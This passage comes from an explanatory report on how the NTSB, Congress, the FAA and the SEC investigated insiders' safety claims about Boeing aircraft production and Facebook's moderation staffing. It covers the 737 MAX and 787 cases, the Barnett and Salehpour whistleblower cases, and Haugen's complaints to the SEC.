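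The board worked out when the work was done by combining Boeing's production records with text messages, photographs, timecards and the badge logs for the fuselage. Boeing had found five faulty rivets next to the plug. Staff of its supplier Spirit AeroSystems were to replace them, but only Boeing's own workers could open the plug. On 17 September someone noted in an internal tracking system that any removal "needs to [be] written first". An entry at 7 a.m. the next day recorded that a mechanic was opening the door. The one door worker who regularly opened plugs was on leave.

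The plug was still open at 5:09 p.m. on 19 September. A photograph sent at about 6:39 p.m. showed it closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The board therefore knew that someone had closed the plug within a period of about an hour and a half, during a shift when no door workers were on duty, but it could not determine who.

Boeing claimed to know more than this. At a media briefing on 25 June 2024, its senior vice president of quality said that "we know the move crew closed the plug", meaning the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. Companies in the party system may not release investigative information without the board's approval, and Boeing had not asked for that approval. Two days later the board cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were still gathering, but imposed no financial penalty.

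At the board's public hearing on 6 August, the same executive again said she believed the move crew had pushed the plug shut. After questioners took her through the timeline, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it. The hearing showed that the company's explanation was a guess, though it did not produce the missing names.

### Training, staffing and production pressure

The board adopted its findings on 24 June 2025, 536 days after the accident. It found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide "adequate training, guidance, and oversight" for its parts removal process. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) also criticised the FAA for not ensuring that Boeing fixed "repetitive and systemic" problems with that process.

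The board examined Boeing's instructions and training as well as the missing paperwork. Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Employees filed 35 internal reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024. Door workers learned mostly by watching colleagues, and Boeing kept no list of the tasks they had to master. Four of the five door workers the board interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors and had never opened a door plug.

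The evidence that poor training caused this particular mistake is less direct. The board acknowledged that it could not determine whether the person who opened the plug had enough training, because it did not know who that person was. All the door workers it interviewed had created removal records before, and even the least experienced understood that removing hardware generally required one. Whoever opened the plug may have known the rule and ignored it. Still, a decade of similar failures makes it hard to blame the whole problem on one careless worker.

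The board examined workers' experience more closely than their numbers. Boeing had lost workers after the two MAX crashes and during the pandemic, then hired quickly from 2022 to raise production. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50 percent a decade earlier to 25 or 30 percent. The NTSB found that Boeing had never assessed the risks of this change and had "missed an opportunity" to reduce them, but it did not include the point in the probable cause. Some workers also complained of manpower shortages. None of the board's 35 findings covers how many people Boeing needed or how much it spent on training them.

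The board could not determine whether production pressure had played a part. Several workers said there was pressure to meet deadlines, though most did not think it excessive, and none said that managers had made them do work beyond their abilities. A few feared reprisals for reporting problems. The board heard from only a small group, and a long work stoppage at Boeing prevented it from surveying more of the workforce. Ed Pierson had told Congress that tired workers make mistakes, but the board neither confirmed nor refuted a similar explanation for the missing bolts. It recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

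## What can Congress compel, and what did it find on Boeing and Facebook?

Congressional committees can subpoena companies and agencies on almost any subject Congress might legislate about, without waiting for an accident. With Boeing and Facebook, they relied mostly on requests. The House Transportation Committee collected about 600,000 pages on the 737 MAX, apparently without subpoenaing Boeing or the FAA, and its Democratic staff published detailed findings in 2020. The senators who took testimony from Frances Haugen in 2021 and Sam Salehpour in 2024 published no comparable findings.

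### Who controls a subpoena

A House committee can issue a subpoena by majority vote, and most let their chair issue one alone. The chair belongs to the party that controls the House. Minority members can write letters and question witnesses, but a company that ignores their letters faces no penalty. Senate committees set their own rules, and some require the chair to get either the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote, which the majority can normally win.

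The Justice Department does not prosecute every contempt case that the House or Senate refers to it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a House subpoena about the attack on the Capitol. The department declined to prosecute Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, whom the House held in contempt in the same inquiry. The department is even less likely to prosecute an official who withholds an agency's records on the President's instructions.

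Either chamber can also ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. The Senate did this in 2016 against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, and won a court order within months. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and sued him that August, but he did not answer its questions until June 2021. House subpoenas also lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so a witness who can afford good lawyers may be able to delay until the subpoena expires.

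The law against unsworn falsehoods also covers written answers. Michael Cohen, once Trump's personal lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to making false statements to Congress in a letter to two committees. A separate law sets a maximum of five years in prison for corruptly obstructing a congressional inquiry, for example by destroying documents that a committee has requested. Neither law requires anyone to answer when a committee asks for voluntary cooperation.

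Committees gather evidence in several ways, and normally only a written report contains findings.

| Step | What happens | What comes out of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request letter | The committee asks for records or answers by a certain date, with no penalty for refusing | Whatever the recipient decides to supply |
| Staff interview | Staff question someone in private and usually keep only notes | Leads, and help in understanding documents |
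| Transcribed interview | A witness agrees to answer staff on the record, usually without an oath | A word-for-word account to compare with documents |
| Hearing | Members question witnesses in public, in the House usually for five minutes each | Testimony and admissions, but no conclusion by the committee |
| Written report | Staff or members set out the evidence and say what they believe it proves | Findings |

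### How the House investigated the 737 MAX

Three days after the second crash, Peter DeFazio, the Democratic chairman of the House Transportation Committee, promised to subpoena Boeing and the FAA if necessary (Jordan, *House Transportation Committee chairman threatens to subpoena Boeing, FAA communication*). He and Rick Larsen, the aviation subcommittee chairman, first requested records on 1 April 2019. By 22 May the committee still had not issued a subpoena, and Shaw (2019), in *Trump’s FAA Is Captured by Boeing, and Only Ted Cruz is Outraged?*, complained that Boeing was giving the committee "Trump-level cooperation".

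Boeing later cooperated much more, at least in the volume of records it provided. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the company provided nearly 550,000 pages. Committee staff counted 23 oversight letters, 12 of which requested records, and two dozen official interviews. Their summary of the inquiry mentions no subpoena.

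Getting access to people took longer. The committee held three hearings without a Boeing witness before it formally invited the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, to a fourth on 30 October 2019, according to the Associated Press' *Boeing chairman, CEO asked to testify at 737 Max hearing*. DeFazio and Larsen also asked, as a courtesy and without a subpoena, to interview employees who could explain particular decisions better than senior managers, according to HeraldNet's *House leaders want to talk to employees who worked on 737 Max*. A Boeing spokesperson responded that the company was "deeply disappointed" that the committee had published private correspondence.

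The FAA and its parent, the Department of Transportation, handed over about 42,000 pages, less than a tenth of what Boeing provided. House Transportation Committee staff called the department's response "inexplicably slow" and seemingly incomplete. The FAA had told them in June 2019 that between 92,265 and 592,915 e-mails might be relevant to a few of their requests, depending on the search terms. In November the staff narrowed their request to 13 searches covering 27 current and former officials. The department sent some records but would not say which searches it had finished or whose files it had checked.

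The department also refused to hand over the FAA's draft review of how it had certified the software involved in both crashes, saying the agency had never finished it. Congressional staff were allowed to read the draft remotely on 1 May 2020. The draft concluded that Boeing had broken no FAA rules.

DeFazio's threat of a subpoena probably worried Boeing more than it worried the department. Boeing wanted permission to fly the MAX again and had to deal with Congress on many other matters. The department knew that a contempt case would go to prosecutors in its own administration. The number of pages Boeing and the FAA turned over is weak evidence of completeness, because both searched their own files.

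Congress can check a company's account by asking others the same question. On 7 June 2019, DeFazio and Larsen asked Boeing, the FAA and United Technologies when each had learned that a cockpit alert on the MAX was defective (Office of Rep. Rick Larsen, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Seek Answers About Delayed Notice*, 2019). The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, gave different readings. It was inoperative on more than 80 percent of the fleet.

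Boeing had publicly blamed the software's supplier, a United Technologies subsidiary. On 20 June a lawyer for the supplier told the House Transportation Committee that Boeing had approved the faulty version in July 2015. Boeing's records, which the committee also obtained, confirmed that it had tested the software that month and missed the problem. They also showed that Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 and planned to leave it unfixed until 2020. Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. The committee established all this without a subpoena, and the documents could be understood without taking an insider's word. The FAA, however, did not consider the alert critical to safety.

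### Insiders' claims and Boeing's records

In an internal complaint that newspapers reported in October 2019, a Boeing engineer alleged that the company had rejected safety improvements to the MAX because of their cost. One was synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of an aircraft's speed that pilots can use to check the measured value. Boeing had already installed it on the 787.

The House Transportation Committee compared the allegation with Boeing e-mails from February 2013. Staff concluded that an engineer had proposed synthetic airspeed and that managers had rejected it. The managers worried about the cost and that the system would force Boeing to abandon its goal of sparing pilots simulator training. The e-mails are strong evidence because they predate the first crash by more than five years. They do not prove that synthetic airspeed would have saved either aircraft, and the staff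 wrote only that it may have made the MAX safer.

A contract helps explain why Boeing cared so much about training. In December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 MAX aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. This makes the engineer's account of his managers' motives more plausible. Without Southwest's help, the committee might never have learned the size of the discount.

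The record of Ed Pierson's warnings about the 737 factory is less complete. On 9 June 2018 he e-mailed Scott Campbell, who managed the 737 programme, to ask for a meeting about safety. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote. The e-mail proves that Pierson sent Campbell a warning. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would stop production over problems like these, and that Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. The staff's account of that reply is based on Pierson's testimony.

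Boeing went on increasing production, and Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October. Other evidence in the same report complicates any link between the two. MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, acted on a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor. A mechanic in Indonesia had fitted that sensor the day before the crash. It came from an older 737, and a repair company in Florida had rebuilt it in 2017, so workers at Boeing's factory could not have installed it badly. This does not explain why the airline had to replace the original sensor, or why one failed on a nearly new Ethiopian Airlines aircraft five months later. Pierson's warning was real, but it remained unproven that tired workers contributed to the crashes.

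A different whistleblower gave the committee the results of a Boeing survey, which needed less interpretation. In November 2016 the company had surveyed its authorised representatives, employees who check its compliance with safety rules on the FAA's behalf. Thirty-nine percent of those who answered said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The summary at the front of the staff report gives only these two figures from the survey. Near the end, the report adds that 97 percent knew how to report such pressure and 90 percent felt comfortable raising it with their managers. Both sets of figures can be accurate, but a reader who stopped at the summary would get a worse impression of Boeing than the whole survey supports.

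The staff came closest to measuring safety resourcing with a Boeing slide presentation from July 2012. To save money, the company had cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, which checks whether changes to an aircraft's electronics have broken anything that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. Insiders can rarely prove such figures on their own. But the staff's summary does not give the original totals, so readers cannot tell whether 2,000 hours was a small or large part of the testing. It also does not identify a fault that the lost hours would have caught.

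The report also cites research by the economist William Lazonick, who calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. Lazonick argued that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. His figures show that Boeing could have afforded more safety work, but not how much it spent on that work or how much the MAX needed.

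### A Democratic report

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and DeFazio and Larsen released it on 16 September 2020, about 18 months after the second crash. Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the committee's leading Republicans on aviation, dismissed it as a "partisan investigative report" and said Congress should act on expert recommendations instead, according to Fortune (2020). They objected that its findings went beyond those of other reviews.

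One review that Republicans preferred came from a committee of experts set up by the Transportation Department. In AJOT's *Senators Sam Graves, Garret Graves Comment on Expert Review*, Sam Graves said that the committee's unanimous conclusions dispelled the idea that the certification system was broken. Democrats drew the opposite lesson from the FAA's view that Boeing had complied with the agency's rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," DeFazio said, as Fortune reported. This argument was about how well a set of rules should work, so reading more of Boeing's e-mails would not have settled it.

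Congress passed legislation despite the split. Later that month, Sam Graves supported a bill to reform certification, though in a statement from the House Transportation Committee (2020) he credited its contents to "thorough, non-partisan, expert reviews". The House passed the bill in November, and a version became law in December as part of a large spending package. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The Democratic staff had argued for this requirement after finding that Boeing had not shared important test results.

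The committee could not punish Boeing. In February 2022, seventeen months after the report, DeFazio and Larsen asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to examine why the FAA had not acted on the company's apparent misconduct. They asked because the FAA had not responded adequately to a November 2021 letter, according to the House Transportation Committee's *T&I Chairs Request DOT OIG Review of FAA’s Oversight* (2022).

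### The 2024 Senate hearings on Boeing

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations took up Salehpour's allegations in 2024. In March, Richard Blumenthal, its Democratic chairman, and Ron Johnson, its senior Republican, wrote to Boeing to ask for records and invite Dave Calhoun, who had replaced Muilenburg as chief executive, to testify. Salehpour appeared on 17 April with a former FAA engineer, an academic and Pierson. Salehpour said that Boeing had forced sections of the 787 together and left gaps that could shorten the aircraft's life, and that managers had retaliated when he complained. Boeing answered that its tests had found no such danger.

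Before Calhoun testified on 18 June, the subcommittee's staff published a memorandum with new allegations and supporting documents. It included a claim by Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at the 737 factory, that Boeing had lost track of hundreds of defective parts and hidden some from FAA inspectors. Blumenthal asked Calhoun how many managers Boeing had fired for retaliating against people who raised concerns. Calhoun did not have a number, but he acknowledged that retaliation happened.

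That admission mattered because the head of the company made it under oath, but it did not establish whether managers had retaliated against Salehpour or Mohawk, or whether the 787 was unsafe. The hearings produced testimony and documents but no finding. The June memorandum presented preliminary information, and the subcommittee appears to have published no final report on Boeing before control of the Senate changed in January 2025.

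### Haugen's testimony

Haugen testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee on 5 October 2021. Much of the questioning concerned teenagers' mental health, but she also said that Facebook struggled to hire enough people, understaffed its projects as a result and then found hiring even harder after each scandal. She said her last team there, which worked against espionage on the platform, could handle only a third of the cases it knew about.

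A list of the team's cases and a staff roster would have done much to test that last claim. Facebook instead responded that day by questioning how much Haugen could have known. A spokeswoman, Lena Pietsch, said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. But Haugen could have known her own team's backlog without meeting top executives. Mark Zuckerberg added in a post that evening that Facebook employed more people to fight harmful content than any other company in its field. The company had said in September that 40,000 people worked on safety and security. Even if that figure was right, one small team could have had three times more work than it could do.

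No committee is known to have compelled Facebook to produce the records that would settle the matter. The House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol came closest when it subpoenaed Meta, Facebook's parent company, in January 2022 and referred to public accounts of the company's civic integrity team, on which Haugen had worked. But its inquiry was about how the attack happened, and its final report did not determine whether Facebook had enough safety staff. Haugen also gave evidence on 25 October 2021 to a UK parliamentary committee, which used it in recommending changes to a proposed online safety law.

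### Do hearings reward accusation over proof?

A senator gets more attention for confronting a chief executive on television than for reading the company's timesheets. Each member also has only a few minutes to ask questions, which is not enough to work through a disputed engineering calculation. Critics can reasonably say that this encourages memorable accusations and leaves nobody responsible for finding out whether they are true. The 2021 and 2024 hearings left questions unresolved, which supports that criticism.

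Some of the work on the 737 MAX is open to a similar complaint. The House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020) announced the Democratic staff's preliminary findings, which were published on 6 March 2020. The staff already had plenty of documents and Muilenburg's testimony, but they did not conduct transcribed interviews with the MAX programme's former general manager and chief engineer, two of the people best placed to contest the findings, until May.

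The final report also overstates its case against Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety. He told staff that he did not recall talking with Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes. The staff found January 2019 e-mails in which he and a Boeing executive arranged to speak the next day about Lion Air, and they wrote that his recollection was "not accurate". They then conceded that they did not know whether the call took place. The e-mails give good reason to doubt Bahrami's memory but do not prove him wrong.

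The same inquiry, however, uncovered evidence that mattered more than any speech at a hearing. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The company told the House Transportation Committee that it had found no record of giving any of them to the FAA and that no rule had required it to. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, said he had not known of the test when he approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016.

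Committees are unusually free to publish a company's confidential material, such as e-mails, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they do in hearings and official reports. Courts often agree to keep a company's documents secret during a lawsuit. The House committee released transcripts of its main interviews and many of the records behind its report, including the full survey of authorised representatives, which is in a published hearing record. Outsiders can use these to check the staff's claims as well as Boeing's. But many footnotes cite documents that remain "on file with the Committee", and the public has to trust the Democratic staff's summary of those.

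The objection is therefore much stronger against a hearing that produces no results than against an eighteen-month inquiry that publishes its evidence. Hearings can also help inquiries obtain evidence. In March 2024, the NTSB chair complained to senators that Boeing had not provided a list of its door workers, and the complaint may have helped in this way.

Congress can also scrutinize other investigators' work. After the Rogers Commission finished its investigation of the Challenger accident, the House Committee on Science and Technology conducted its own review and published a report in October 1986. The committee agreed that the booster joint had failed but disputed the Commission's emphasis on poor communication, because managers at every level had known about the problems with the joint.

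## What did regulators do with insiders' reports about Boeing and Facebook?

Regulators can inspect or punish a company without waiting for an accident, but they rarely have to tell anyone whether an insider was right. The FAA investigated Sam Salehpour's allegations about Boeing's 787 but has apparently never published its conclusions. John Barnett, another Boeing employee, complained of retaliation and died about seven years later, before the Labor Department had held a hearing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would not say whether it was investigating Frances Haugen's complaints about Facebook.

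### What the FAA can do without an accident

Boeing must hold a production certificate from the FAA to build airliners. The certificate requires it to follow an approved quality system, keep manufacturing records and admit the agency's inspectors. Factories that the FAA considers high risk, including the 737 plant in Renton, have at least 18 audits a year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The FAA may arrive unannounced, but it usually gives one or two weeks' notice so that the right people and records are available, which also gives the factory time to tidy up.

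The FAA's strongest power is to withhold approval. The agency stopped 787 deliveries for nearly a year between 2021 and 2022, partly because of tiny gaps in the fuselage. It also took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 787, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to fly. After the door plug blowout in January 2024, it limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, down from as many as 52 in 2018. These measures cost Boeing far more than a typical fine, and the FAA did not have to ask a court for them.

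### One complaint, two agencies

When an aviation worker reports a hazard and is then punished, the FAA looks only at the alleged safety violation, and the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules on the alleged retaliation, according to the FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program*. The law that created this system, known as AIR21, covered airlines and their contractors in its 2001 version, which appears in the US Code as *Protection of employees providing air safety information*. The current version also covers aircraft manufacturers.

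Under the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, as published by OSHA, an employee has 90 days from the retaliation to complain. The Labor Department must tell the employer and the FAA what the complaint alleges. It then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the employee. The employee has to show that his report was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated him the same way without the report. Either side can object to the decision and ask for a hearing. An employee who wins can get his job back, with back pay and damages. The parties can also settle before the final order.

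AIR21 protects reports of an "alleged violation", so an employee can win a retaliation case without proving that any aircraft was unsafe. The Labor Department must send the employee its written findings on retaliation, but the law does not require the FAA to tell him what it concluded about safety.

### John Barnett's seven years

Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. He alleged that metal shavings had been left on wiring, that emergency oxygen systems often failed, and that defective parts had gone missing. The FAA acted quickly on the missing parts. In 2017 it reviewed his concerns, established that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 nonconforming parts, and ordered the company to fix the problem.

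Barnett retired early in 2017, by his account under pressure from Boeing, and brought a retaliation case under AIR21. The case took more than three years to reach one of the Labor Department's administrative law judges, on 4 February 2021, according to the docket in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case's Legal Docket* (2024). Boeing asked the judge to dismiss part of the case and brought a counterclaim for breach of contract. The department's judges rejected the request in May 2022 and dismissed the counterclaim that November.

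In September 2023, Barnett won an order compelling Boeing to produce evidence, and in December a second order granted part of what he asked for. The docket lists a hearing notice from July 2023, although Whistleblower Network News reported that the department had never scheduled a hearing. No hearing had taken place by 7 March 2024, when lawyers questioned Barnett under oath in a deposition. He died two days later, before they had finished questioning him, and police concluded that he had taken his own life.

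In June 2024 the Senate subcommittee published some of the evidence by attaching Barnett's deposition to a memorandum about Boeing, so outsiders could read his sworn account. The Labor Department had not yet ruled on whether Boeing had punished him.

### Sam Salehpour's unpublished report

Salehpour's allegations covered nearly 1,000 787s and about 400 777s, according to KREM's *Boeing whistleblower warns of 'shortcuts' in 787, 777 Dreamliner production*. His claim about the 787 concerned the joints between fuselage sections. Workers push two sections together, measure any gap and, if it is too wide, fill it with thin pieces called shims. They then pull the sections into their final position and fasten them. If workers leave a wide gap unfilled, the fasteners pull the parts closer together and put the joint under permanent stress, which could start cracks after many flights.

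The Chronicle reported Salehpour's claim that Boeing's own inspections of 26 aircraft had found gaps wider than the limit of five thousandths of an inch on nearly 99 percent of them. Boeing had already acknowledged excessive gaps on some aircraft and had fixed undelivered ones because they did not meet the specification, but it denied the gaps were dangerous. Its test aircraft had similar gaps and had gone through 165,000 simulated flights without structural damage. The Daily Herald reported that Hart-Smith, a former Boeing engineer whom managers had once sidelined for criticising the 787's design, also defended the aircraft.

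An independent regulator with access to Boeing's measurements and test results was well placed to resolve this. Salehpour reported his concerns to the FAA in January 2024, and by April the agency had confirmed it was investigating. In December an FAA investigator told his lawyer, Debra Katz, that the report was finished and would be "issued immediately". Six months later Katz wrote to the agency's acting head asking where it was, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*.

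Katz wrote that she understood from the investigator's comments that the FAA had substantiated many of Salehpour's concerns. In a separate statement, his lawyers said more firmly that the agency had assured them its findings supported him. Both accounts come from Salehpour's side, and the public cannot read the report itself. Neither specifies which concerns the FAA accepted, or whether it agreed with him about the danger as well as the gaps.

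In August 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of some 787s for a problem that sounds very similar. Gaps between parts of a wing joint may have been too wide, and the force used to pull the parts together could cause cracks at the fastener holes. The order covers 17 US-registered aircraft, according to Infobae's *La FAA ordenó inspecciones en aviones Boeing 787 por un defecto* (2026), and 77 worldwide, according to AIAA's *FAA Mandates 787 Inspections After Wing Shim Issue Raises Fatigue Concerns* (2026). Boeing said the errors dated from 2019 and that it had since corrected them in production.

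The order makes Salehpour's account of how cracks might form more plausible, but it does not prove him right. It followed an investigation by Boeing and concerns a wing joint on a small number of aircraft, whereas he was describing fuselage joints on almost the whole fleet. The order also weakens an argument Boeing made in 2024, when it pointed out that maintenance checks on almost 700 aircraft had found no fatigue. When the FAA proposed the order in March 2026, it said that Boeing's existing inspections were "not adequate to detect cracking" with sufficient probability before the structure failed, as FlightGlobal reported. That judgement applied to the wing joint, but it shows why clean maintenance records may not rule out Salehpour's claim.

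In another 787 case, in 2024, a Boeing employee noticed that colleagues had recorded tests of the joint between wing and fuselage without doing them. Boeing itself told the FAA, which opened an investigation, according to Inc.'s *Boeing Turbulence Continues as FAA Investigates Improper Wing Safety Tests*. Boeing said there was no immediate danger, but it had to retest aircraft still in production. Because Boeing accepted that the tests had been skipped, the employee did not need the FAA to take his side against the company.

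### The 2024 production audit

The FAA's audit after the door plug blowout better shows what a regulator can discover. Between 8 January and 15 February 2024, about 35 staff examined 737 MAX production at Boeing's Renton factory and Spirit AeroSystems' plant in Kansas. Boeing had about 48 hours' notice. The FAA's 116-page letter of 7 March listed 97 alleged breaches by Boeing and 21 by Spirit.

One mechanic took a one-inch piece of a ruler out of his wallet to measure a narrow gap. He said that he had used it for at least three years, that other door mechanics did the same, and that they had asked for a proper tool without success. His account resembles many insider safety claims, except that an inspector saw the makeshift tool firsthand. The FAA also recorded 23 examples of workers who did not follow procedures or lacked proficiency, and concluded that Boeing was failing to ensure that many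 employees had the right training or experience.

The audit provided less evidence about whether Boeing employed enough people. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Boeing had eliminated 900 quality inspectors in 2019 and 2020 and given some of their work to production staff. The FAA had objected to unauthorised people carrying out inspections, but told the subcommittee that Boeing had since corrected this. One FAA official recalled telling Boeing that "we don't care who inspects, we just want it inspected". Another said that the cuts could have affected safety or quality. The FAA can penalise an unauthorised signature under a rule about who may sign for an inspection, but that rule does not establish whether cutting 900 inspectors left Boeing with too few.

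In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged hundreds of breaches of the quality system at the Boeing and Spirit factories. It also alleged that a Boeing employee who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf had judged a 737 MAX noncompliant, and that a colleague pressed the employee to approve it anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing had 30 days to respond. Boeing had settled earlier cases in 2021 for at least $17 million, partly over nonconforming wing components on 178 MAX aircraft.

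Boeing has meanwhile regained much of its freedom from FAA restrictions. On 17 July 2026 the FAA let it resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, citing eight months of data that showed consistent quality (FAA, 2026). By November 2026 Boeing was building 42 MAX aircraft a month and hoped to reach 47.

### Can the FAA judge its own oversight?

The FAA had examined the 787's gaps itself before it allowed deliveries to resume in 2022. If it now agreed with Salehpour about the danger, it would have to explain why it had let those aircraft fly. There is no evidence that it withheld the report for this reason, but it should expect people to suspect that it did, and publishing the report would be the obvious way to answer them.

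In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA from outside the agency, concluded that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing production issues were "not effective" (DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024). The FAA's audits were not comprehensive enough to find important problems, according to Shepardson's *US says FAA oversight of Boeing production 'not effective'* (2024), and the agency did not use data to decide where to look, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). The special audit suggests the same, since it found 97 alleged breaches by Boeing, whose Renton factory the FAA was already auditing at least 18 times a year.

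The inspector general also examined an August 2023 request by FAA oversight staff, made five months before the blowout, to let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates. The staff cited steady improvement in Boeing's aircraft, but the FAA's own data showed that production quality was getting worse, as the Senate Commerce Committee noted. The FAA may well have had better grounds when it restored the authority in 2026. But an insider who disagreed would need the underlying data to show that the agency had repeated its earlier mistake.

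FAA employees can have similar trouble getting their concerns addressed. After smoke from an engine system entered two 737 MAX aircraft in 2023, the agency's accident investigators recommended changing take-off procedures, but an FAA review board declined. The inspector general later found that the agency had followed its own policy but that the board had not addressed all the investigators' safety concerns, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*. In another case, a whistleblower complained about the FAA's delays in processing medical certificates. The Transportation Secretary received the complaint for investigation, but the FAA's own audit office investigated it, according to the US Office of Special Counsel (2026).

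The FAA is therefore more reliable at testing claims about Boeing than claims that the FAA itself missed something. Outside auditors can test claims about the FAA's own mistakes, but they choose their own subjects or take requests from Congress. The inspector general opened another audit in November 2026, this time of how the FAA oversees manufacturers' suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

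### Haugen's ten complaints to the SEC

Facebook had no equivalent of the FAA, since no American agency licensed social networks or inspected their moderation work. The SEC could subpoena the company's records if it opened a formal investigation, and federal law offered Haugen some protection from retaliation and a share of any large penalty. But the SEC has no authority over product safety, so each complaint had to allege that Facebook had misled investors.

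Just Security summarised the eight complaints from 2021. Whistleblower Aid, which represented Haugen, filed two more in February 2022, according to Gizmodo's *The Facebook Whistleblower's New SEC Complaints Hit Meta in the Money Bags*. The table lists the allegations, which Facebook disputed in general terms.

| Subject | What Facebook allegedly told people | What its records allegedly showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
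| Teenagers' health | Mark Zuckerberg did not believe the platforms harmed children | 17 percent of teenage girls on Instagram said it made eating problems worse |
| Attack on the Capitol | Facebook removed content that incited violence | It acted on as little as 1 percent of violent speech |
| Violence abroad | It was "committed to international issues" | It lacked the language skills to moderate content in every region |
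| Prominent accounts | The same rules applied to everyone | Many of the nearly one million accounts and pages in a special programme were exempt |
| Ranking of posts | A 2018 change put friends and family first | Staff projected that dropping the new measure would cut misinformation by 30 to 50 percent |
| Human trafficking | It prohibited trafficking and removed such content | It took too little action on abuse that it had confirmed |
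| User numbers | Duplicate accounts were 5 to 10 percent of the total | Advertising figures ignored duplicates, and young Americans were leaving |
| Hate speech | It proactively removed over 90 percent of what it identified | It removed as little as 3 to 5 percent of all hate speech |
| Climate (2022) | Executives stressed their commitment to the issue | It had no coherent policy on climate misinformation until 2021 |
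| Covid-19 (2022) | Executives described a limited problem | About a third of American users reported seeing misleading content about the virus and voting |

### What the SEC would have to prove

The SEC would have to prove that Facebook knowingly made false or misleading statements that mattered to investors' decisions, according to Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook*. This slightly overstates the need to prove knowledge. Recklessness is also enough for deliberate fraud, and the SEC can bring some lesser charges over careless statements made while a company is selling securities.

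In *Facebook whistleblower claims may not amount to securities fraud*, the securities lawyer Howard Fischer doubted that the complaints would succeed. A single counterexample refutes a company's promise to remove all misinformation, but Facebook had mostly said that it was trying hard. Fischer argued that staff disagreements about whether it was doing enough would not prove fraud. He also thought the alleged harm to investors was speculative, since it depended on users learning of the dangers and leaving.

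The SEC had already brought a broadly similar case against Facebook, which paid $100 million in 2019 to settle allegations about how it had disclosed the misuse of users' data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower's Claims Test SEC's Reach* reported that David Rosenfeld, a former SEC official, thought the complaint about user numbers came closest to the agency's usual work. Investors care about user numbers because advertisers pay to reach users.

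The complaint about languages was closest to a claim about safety resourcing, and it was probably among the hardest to prosecute, because a company can be "committed to international issues" on almost any budget. If Facebook had said it employed 500 Burmese-speaking moderators when it employed 50, the SEC could have checked the claim against payroll records. A securities regulator has less to test when a company describes its safety work vaguely than when it publishes numbers.

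### What the SEC's silence means

Haugen's lawyer said in 2021 that the SEC was in contact with her legal team, but the agency declined to confirm an investigation. This is its normal practice, and a sensible one, because news of an inquiry can depress a company's share price even if the allegations turn out to be false, and may help people identify the informant. The SEC also usually says nothing when it closes an investigation without bringing charges.

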